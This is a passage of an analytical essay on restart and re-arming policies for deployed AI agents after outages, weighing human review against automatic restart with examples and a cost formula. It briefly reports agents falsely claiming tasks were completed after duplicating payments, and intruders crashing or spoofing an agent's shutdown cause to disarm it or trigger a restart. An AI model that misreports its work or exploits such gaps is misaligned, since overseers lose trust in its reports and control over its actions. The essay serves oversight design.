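The ten-hour figure also assumes that people start at once and work without a break. If the ten people work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and the power fails at 22:00 on a Monday, the first agent waits eleven hours. The team re-arms 1,600 agents by 17:00 on Tuesday and finishes the other 400 at 11:00 on Wednesday, 37 hours after the outage. If the power fails at 22:00 on a Friday instead, the last agent waits 85 hours, until 11:00 on Tuesday.

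Even during working hours, an outage that disarms the agents also creates other work for the staff. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, emergency operators took 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and calls to the fire department rose by 58% over 24 hours. A company's technicians would be repairing servers and answering colleagues' questions when the agents needed re-arming. The number of people available, *k*, is therefore probably lowest when *N* is highest.

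The outage sets *N* and the staff rota sets *k*, so on the day people can change only *s*, the time they spend on each decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description worked at a median speed that would let ten people clear 2,000 agents in 54 minutes, but they approved more than half of the harmful requests. A long queue pushes careful people towards the same hasty approval, so the latch can cause hours of delay and still let bad payments through.

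A mass disarming can happen without a power cut. The design described earlier disarms an agent when its model version changes, so an upgrade by the model's developer could put every agent that uses the model in the queue on the same morning. The owner can at least plan for an upgrade and spread it over several days, but has no such chance with a faulty update.

### When each machine needs a pair of hands

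On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. The affected devices included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services.

Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so their owners couldn't send them a correction over the network. TechTarget reported that staff had to apply the workaround to each machine by hand. An analyst quoted in TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike* said the procedure was to attach a physical keyboard, start the computer in Safe Mode, a restricted mode, remove the faulty update and restart. Microsoft later released a tool that automated some of these steps, but it ran from a USB stick or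 other start-up media, so someone usually still had to work on each computer.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike outage (Rogelberg, 2024, *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*). Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the outage cost $500 million and that staff had reset 40,000 servers by hand (Texas Public Radio, 2024, *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*). The outage also disrupted the system that matches crews to flights, so Delta could have an aircraft ready to leave but have trouble finding its pilots.

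If each reset took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, resetting 40,000 servers would take 10,000 hours of labour. Finishing in five days would require 83 people working at any given time, day and night, or a total of about 250 people in eight-hour shifts.

These computers were broken, but a disarmed agent works and needs only a person's permission to restart. Re-arming an agent from a phone takes far less effort than attaching a keyboard to a server. The outage is a better guide to what would happen if the permission service failed, or if a faulty update stopped every agent from producing its restart report. The owner would then have to repair each agent before anyone could re-arm it.

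Restarting fixed some of the computers. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users that a machine with an internet connection would try to download the correction each time it started, but might need several restarts before it stayed connected long enough. TechRepublic mentions users of Microsoft's cloud who succeeded after as many as 15 restarts. A computer that stayed off after its first crash until someone came to it would have missed those chances to download the correction. This is a good argument for letting an agent's software restart by itself while disarmed, so that it can download a correction without being able to pay anyone.

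### Agents that depend on one another

A job that needs several agents stays stopped until a person has re-armed all of them. Suppose one agent updates suppliers' details, another enters new invoices in the accounts and a third pays those invoices. Re-arming the third agent first achieves nothing if the second hasn't entered the invoices. If people re-arm the 2,000 agents in random order over ten hours, a job that needs *m* of them waits on average *m*/(*m* + 1) of the ten hours.

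| Agents the job needs | Average wait before the job can run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 4 | 8 hours |
| 9 | 9 hours |

Splitting work among more agents therefore slows recovery, even though the queue has not grown. The team can avoid most of this delay by re-arming each group together and in the right order, but only if it has listed, before the outage, which agents depend on which.

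Agents can also form a loop like the one between the Dali's pump and generators. For example, an agent might renew a company's digital certificates, the files its computers use to recognise one another. The permission service needs a valid certificate to accept the bookkeeper's login. If the certificate expires while the agent is disarmed, the bookkeeper can't log in to re-arm the agent that would renew it. In normal operation, the agent renews each certificate in time, so nobody notices the loop.

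The delay before such a failure makes it harder to trace. On the Dali, the fuel pressure dropped about a minute after power returned. A certificate might not expire until three weeks after an outage, when everyone would have stopped thinking about the outage. To find these loops, an owner has to test each agent by leaving it disarmed for longer than any supply it maintains will last.

Encrypted disks caused a related problem in the CrowdStrike outage. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can require a recovery key before anyone can repair the computer. Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, found that organisations that hadn't planned for this faced an expensive recovery by hand. If a company stores its recovery keys only on a server that has also crashed, it can't get the keys until it repairs the server, and it may need one of those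 keys to do so.

If systems depend on each other to restart, something outside that loop has to start them. On a ship, the emergency generator can do this because it starts independently of the main power system. The Dali's emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, though international rules allow only 45. The NTSB thinks this was probably because a switch did not signal in time that an air damper was open, and the generator could not start without that signal. The NTSB noted that a generator could instead start while its damper was opening, with an alarm to alert the crew if the damper stuck.

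A restart report for an agent can cause the same trouble. If the permission service refuses every press until the bank confirms the status of each payment, an outage at the bank also keeps the agent from doing work unrelated to payments.

### The agents most exposed

Waiting for a person to restart an agent is most dangerous when the agent's work can become urgent without warning, especially at night, or when its equipment keeps running without it. Three kinds of deployment fit this description well.

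Waiting for a person can do harm in security monitoring. Suppose an agent watches a company's network and disconnects any computer that an intruder has taken over. Disconnecting a computer is an effect, so after a restart the disarmed agent can detect and report the intruder but can't stop the attack. If nobody reads the report until 9:00 the next morning, the intruder has all night to copy files or move to other computers. An intruder can also exploit the no-volt release deliberately, by crashing the agent or cutting its power to disarm it until a person arrives. An intruder who knows the rule would do this on a Friday evening, when nobody might return until Monday. The machinery rules didn't need to cover this, because a hazard such as a saw blade can't deliberately trigger the release.

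An agent that monitors patients' heart rates and oxygen levels might page a nurse when a reading falls. Unless the owner defines a page as a report, a strict latch would block it as an effect, and the disarmed agent would record a patient's falling oxygen level in a report that nobody had opened. As with the agent that telephones about a warm vaccine refrigerator, a false alarm does little harm, so the owner should exempt pages from the latch. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the agent can also change the rate of a drug pump, because an out-of-date instruction could then injure the patient directly.

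A hospital also has to expect many of its monitoring agents to stop at once. Fortune (2024) lists hospitals among the organisations that the CrowdStrike update disrupted. If one faulty update disarmed the agents on every ward, the nurses would have to watch the patients themselves while re-arming the agents.

When an agent that controls running equipment restarts and has to wait for a person, the equipment stays on the last setting the agent ordered. Suppose an agent manages the heating and vents of a commercial greenhouse. On a cold morning it closes the vents and turns up the heat, and just afterward, at 6:00, a brief fault restarts its computer but doesn't cut power to the heaters. By noon the sun is out, the vents are still closed and the plants are dying, while the agent reports accurate temperatures and waits for someone to re-arm it. A separate thermostat that cuts off the heaters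 would limit the damage but wouldn't open the vents.

In the same greenhouse, automatic restart could hurt a technician if the agent opened a vent they were repairing. The NTSB's advice for the Dali's breakers suits this agent better than always restarting automatically or always waiting for a person. The agent should restart by itself while the greenhouse is operating and wait for a person while anyone is working on the vents.

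## Restarting automatically within limits

Some machines restart by themselves, but only after a pause, for a limited number of tries, with reduced powers, or under conditions set in advance. An agent could be restarted in any of these ways, and for many agents one of them would probably work better than waiting for a person every time or restarting every time.

### Time delays

Relays that protect motors use two kinds of time delay. A trip delay keeps the motor running through a short dip in the supply, and a restart delay keeps a stopped motor off for a set time so that it doesn't switch on and off rapidly. The Littelfuse TVW relay has both, and its restart delay begins as soon as the motor stops. If a voltage fault lasts longer than that delay, the motor starts as soon as the fault clears, without warning to anyone who has reached into the machine.

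*Undervoltage*, Whitfield's guide to a superseded edition of the British wiring rules, accepts a trip delay where equipment can run safely at low voltage for a short time, provided the delay doesn't slow protective systems. An agent's lease works as a trip delay because it lets the agent keep running through a short network fault. By the same principle, a stop order should take effect at once, even if the lease has time left.

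A restart delay gives late requests time to finish, just as waiting for a person does. Suppose the bank completes or rejects every order within ten minutes, and its list of payments can be two minutes out of date. An agent that waits twelve minutes after sending an order can then check the list and reliably tell whether the payment went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that if a service can't recognise repeated requests and sets no such time limit, no amount of checking makes a retry safe. Few services publish a limit. In the paper's tests, when the original request was still under way, leading models duplicated its effect in 56% of cases.

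A delay of a few minutes does little harm, so it is worth adding to almost any automatic restart. But it helps only with what the agent had already sent. If the owner has found the thirteenth invoice to be fraudulent, the agent won't learn that by waiting.

### A warning that somebody can cancel

Some uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep equipment running through a power cut, can restart themselves after a warning. One model does this only if a drained battery was the sole reason it shut down and no hardware alarm is active. When mains power returns, a horn sounds, and an operator has 60 seconds to cancel. If the restart runs into a problem, the unit stops trying until somebody investigates.

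The weakness of this design is that it treats a lack of objection as permission to restart. The unit restarts even if the room is empty and nobody hears the horn. Likewise, an agent restarts even if nobody reads its 3 a.m. notice in the finance team's chat. The owner can make the warning period run only during working hours, but then an agent that stops at night waits almost as long as it would for a person to re-arm it.

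If anyone on the team cancels, the agent should stay disarmed instead of starting another countdown. Frequent warnings use up people's attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats as a limited budget.

### A few tries, then lockout

A recloser is a switch on a power line that opens when a fault occurs, waits briefly and closes again. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains that reclosers work well on overhead lines because most faults there are temporary, such as an animal touching a wire. A recloser may reclose two or three times, typically within about 30 seconds, according to *Reclose Blocking Automated* from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. If the fault is still there, it locks out and the utility has to send a crew.

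Sending a crew after every fault would be unworkable. *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review Best Practice* (2022), from Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority, summarises a 1962 court case about reclosers. The court noted that circuit breakers on a system the size of the Tennessee Valley Authority's operated about 1,000 times a week. If the utility had to investigate each interruption, it would spend all its time patrolling lines.

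A 1976 case in the same review shows the same danger as the workshop accident, but with less than a minute between the power loss and the restart. At a test site in Nevada, the mast of a drilling machine touched an overhead line. The line's breakers cut the power, but the system was set to restore it automatically up to three times: immediately, after 15 seconds and after another 30. A worker touched the machine and died. The appeal court said touching it might have been partly justified if the worker believed the first contact had cut the power.

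Reclosing onto a fallen tree can also start a wildfire, according to EPRI's *Reclose Blocking*, so some utilities turn off automatic reclosing for the dry season or in weather that makes fire likely. However, Utah's largest power provider warns in Deseret News' *How Rocky Mountain Power plans to handle a potentially active fire season* (2026) that its fire precautions can create "longer or more frequent outages". When a line trips in a wildfire, BPA (2026), a US federal power agency, keeps it off until staff have inspected it. An agent's owner could similarly suspend automatic retries for a few weeks after the bank warns of a wave of fake invoices.

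Service managers also limit retries. When a program is set to restart after a crash, systemd, the service manager on most Linux computers, waits a tenth of a second before each restart and stops trying after five starts within ten seconds, by default (Stapelberg, 2024). A developer quoted by Ebner (2025), in *services*, points out that a program that fails immediately can use up all five starts in half a second. If that program depends on a database that takes a minute to come back after a power cut, systemd will have stopped trying before the database is ready. Stapelberg's remedy is to wait one second between tries and remove the limit, but a broken program can then keep restarting indefinitely.

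The default limit also misses slow failures. An agent that pays an invoice and crashes once a minute never makes five starts in ten seconds, so it could keep restarting and paying invoices all night. Copes, in *Reliability and resources*, advises owners to set an alert on the number of restarts, because a program that restarts fifty times a day can still look healthy whenever someone checks. Once a program reaches the limit, it stays stopped until somebody clears the limit with a command. A reboot also clears it, so the limit isn't a true lockout. For an agent, the permission service should count each task's restarts over a whole day and keep that count through a reboot.

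Retries are riskier for an agent than for most power lines, because a failed try may already have changed something. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in simulated apps in which an agent carried on after its code failed partway through making changes. They estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries did harm. Two thirds of the harmful ones duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. If three tries each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful recovery would be 57%.

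Software that looks only for repeated calls would miss much of this harm. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, such a rule found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harmful recoveries. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with small changes instead of working out whether the fault would persist.

An agent therefore needs a limit on which actions it may retry, as well as on how often. Without proof that the first attempt failed permanently, a retry is safe only if the service still recognises the original idempotency key, and keys can expire. In the service that Liu and colleagues simulated, they last 24 hours, so a key from Friday evening would expire before a person restarted the agent on Monday.

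### Restarting with reduced powers

In a reduced mode, a restarted agent can raise alarms, such as pages to nurses, but can't cause any other effects. If raising alarms is the agent's whole job, almost nothing is lost while it waits for a person. The mode helps the bill-paying agent less, because it can prepare its restart report but can't pay the invoices.

Stopping is dangerous for some machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot supporting a person or holding a hazardous object, which may have to put its load down safely or hand over to a human before stopping. A drone can't just stop in the air either. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes an optional time limit on flights. The drone warns its operator at 90% of the limit and flies back by itself when it reaches the limit.

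The greenhouse agent could have a similar fallback, in which a simple controller moves the vents and heaters to moderate settings the grower chose in advance. This might waste fuel, but the plants would be less likely to die by noon. The controller would still need an interlock to keep the vents from moving while a technician worked on them.

A reduced mode can end too easily. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes a solar telescope's agent system, which falls back to summarising data after three failed attempts to reach its language model. A single successful call restores full operation without human involvement. That is reasonable for the telescope, because separate safety software checks every command. It would not be enough for a payments agent, because a working connection is no evidence that the invoices are still valid.

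A reduced mode can also hide an outage. Because reports keep arriving, colleagues may not notice that the agent has stopped paying bills. Each report should therefore begin by stating what the agent can't currently do. The owner also has to define "alarm" narrowly, perhaps as a message to named employees. Otherwise an email telling a supplier to expect payment could count as an alarm.

### Letting the cause of the restart decide

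Drone autopilots have to allow for restarts in mid-air. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, uses a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the software hangs. In an early version of this feature, the software restored the home position and the aircraft's estimated tilt from less than a third of a second before the fault. It kept the motors disarmed until the pilot re-armed them, but skipped the usual safety checks when the pilot did so, because a pilot whose aircraft is falling has no time for them.

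ArduPilot's current manual, *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump*, says the reset "may or may not save the vehicle". A stricter rule applies to serious software faults. Since version 4.5.1, if such a fault has left a crash record, the autopilot will not arm until someone erases the record by reinstalling the software. An owner can switch this rule off, but the manual advises against it.

An agent's restart rule could similarly depend on what stopped it, as long as the rule also accounts for unfinished work. A power cut is harmless if the agent was idle, but not if it was halfway through a payment.

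| What stopped the agent | Was an effect under way? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A planned update, after the agent had finished its current step | No | It restarts automatically |
| A short power cut | No | It restarts automatically after a delay |
| A crash or power cut | Yes, or nobody can tell | A person re-arms it |
| An unknown cause | Either | A person re-arms it |
| A stop order | Either | It stays in lockout |

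This is less strict than disarming the agent after every reboot, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to approve routine updates. As in the restart report, the information in the first two columns has to come from the server's log and the gate.

Rules that depend on the cause of a shutdown fail when the software gets the cause wrong. *Plane Failsafe Function* says, for example, that ArduPilot's ordinary failsafe doesn't detect brownouts or reboots in the air. Two causes can also coincide, such as when the power fails just after somebody has ordered the agent to stop. The power supply with the horn allows for this by restarting only if an empty battery was the sole cause. An intruder who made a crash look like a planned update would also get an automatic restart.

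Code for rare events can also stop working if nobody tests it. In a forum thread, *Novice : Software crash handling in PX4*, someone asks what happens if the autopilot software crashes in flight. Someone replies that PX4 once had code for rebooting in the air, but it probably no longer works because nobody seems to have tested it recently. An owner who writes restart rules for an agent therefore has to keep testing each one.

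### Permission given in advance

Sometimes nobody is able to re-arm a machine after it restarts. The release notes for Auterion's drone autopilot, *APX4 3.4.8*, describe a setting that arms the drone automatically when it starts, once its pre-flight checks pass. Auterion intends it for places where radio restrictions or other circumstances prevent anyone from arming the drone remotely. The checks cover only the drone, so it may arm while the person who switched it on is still standing next to the propellers.

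The owner of the bill-paying agent could give a similar permission. After a power cut of less than two hours at night, it might let the agent pay known suppliers up to $500 an invoice and $2,000 in total before 9:00, if no action's outcome is uncertain. Unlike other approvals, this one can remain valid after a restart, because the owner wrote it for an outage. It should be stored in the permission service with an expiry date, so that somebody has to reconsider it when the agent's work changes.

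*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends much the same division, with routine work continuing inside a declared boundary and people reviewing cases where their judgement matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for such a boundary, under which an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. A gate can check the cost against the limit and the action against a list of irreversible ones. The chance of success is harder to check, and the agent's own estimate deserves little trust. In the tests in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an effect.

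With advance permission, the agent can restart without waiting for a person. But the conditions cover only the dangers that the owner thought of. The rule above would let the agent pay a known supplier using new bank details that came from a fraudster, unless the owner had also excluded payments to recently changed bank details.

### When waiting is worth the cost

An owner can choose between waiting and restarting by comparing the harm that a review would prevent with what the wait would cost. Waiting for a person is worth it when

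*q* × *p* × *H* > *c* × *W* + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that a restart without review does harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *q* is the share of harmful restarts that the reviewer catches. On the other side, *c* is the cost of each hour the agent is stopped, *W* is the number of hours it waits, and *r* is the cost of the review.

The figures below are invented. The payments agent belongs to a larger company than the one in the earlier examples, and the monitoring agent calls a technician when equipment overheats.

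| | Payments agent | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful restarts caught, *q* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Size of the harm, *H* | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm that a review prevents, on average | $600 | $3 |
| Cost of waiting 4 hours | 4 × $40 + $20 = $180 | 4 × $500 = $2,000, before the cost of the review |
| Better choice | Wait | Restart |

The in-between designs change these figures. A delay lowers *p* by letting late requests go through, a reduced mode lowers *c*, and a spending limit lowers *H*. If a limit and a daily check of the accounts kept the payments agent's possible loss to $10,000, a review would prevent only $120 of harm on average, and restarting automatically would be cheaper. But if each hour of waiting cost $10 instead of $40, the wait and review would cost $60, and waiting would again be better.

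The rule also applies to a cancellable restart. Suppose the payments agent restarts half an hour after sending a warning, somebody reads the warning with probability *v*, and that person catches harmful restarts as often as a reviewer would. The delay costs $20 each time. If somebody reads the warning, that costs another $20 and prevents $600 of harm on average, so the expected net saving is $580 × *v* − $20. Waiting four hours for a guaranteed review costs $180 and prevents the same $600 of harm, a net saving of $420. The warning is therefore better only if *v* is above 76%, which is plausible at 11 a.m. but not at 3 a.m.

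One missed error can also cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing an agent's actions against the expected harm, and includes a term for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions. If a restarted agent saves false bank details for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, so *H* should include all of them.

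### Which figures could reverse the answer

For the payments agent, each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Restarting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful restarts caught, *q* | 60% | Below 18% |
| Chance of harm, *p* | 2% | Below 0.6% |
| Size of the harm, *H* | $50,000 | Below $15,000 |
| Hourly cost of waiting, *c* | $40 | Above $145 |
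| Hours waited, *W* | 4 | Above 14.5 |
| Cost of the review, *r* | $20 | Above $440 |

The two least certain inputs are *q* and *p*. The evidence for *q* falls on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while volunteers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused about three quarters of harmful requests. An owner can measure *q* by occasionally adding a false invoice to a restart report, with the gate set to block it, and seeing whether the bookkeeper objects.

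Trofimov and Novikov's estimate of 24.6% is a starting point for *p*, but it applies only when the interruption leaves a change half finished. For *p* to be 2%, as in the example, about one restart in twelve would have to follow such an interruption. For *p* to be at the 0.6% threshold, it would be about one in forty. The actual rate can be measured from the gate's log. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%, and most of the cases came from a simulated shopping app after ordinary coding errors. It also leaves out the risk that an invoice went out of date during the outage.

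*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when people can relax its approval requirements. Data on restarts accumulate slowly. If each restart had a 0.6% chance of causing harm, a run of 500 harmless restarts would still happen by luck about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for treating luck as an unlikely explanation. An agent that restarts once a month would take about 42 years to complete 500 restarts. An owner can collect the data faster by repeatedly crashing a test copy of the agent that uses dummy accounts, as long as someone also plays the part of a colleague who pays an invoice by hand during the outage.

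The length of the wait is easier to estimate, but it varies with the time of day and the queue of other agents. If the payments agent stops at 17:30 and nobody reviews it until 9:00, it waits 15.5 hours, just past the threshold. But an unpaid invoice probably costs less than $40 an hour overnight, when the bank and the supplier are closed, so the owner should use the actual cost of those hours. The rule also uses averages, so a company that couldn't survive losing $50,000 should wait even where the rule narrowly favours restarting.

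The monitoring agent is much further from the point at which waiting for a review becomes worthwhile. Even if the review were free, the possible harm would have to exceed about $3.3 million, or the agent's absence would have to cost less than 75 cents an hour. Reasonable corrections to the guesses wouldn't change either figure that much, but giving the agent a riskier task, such as adjusting drug pumps, could.
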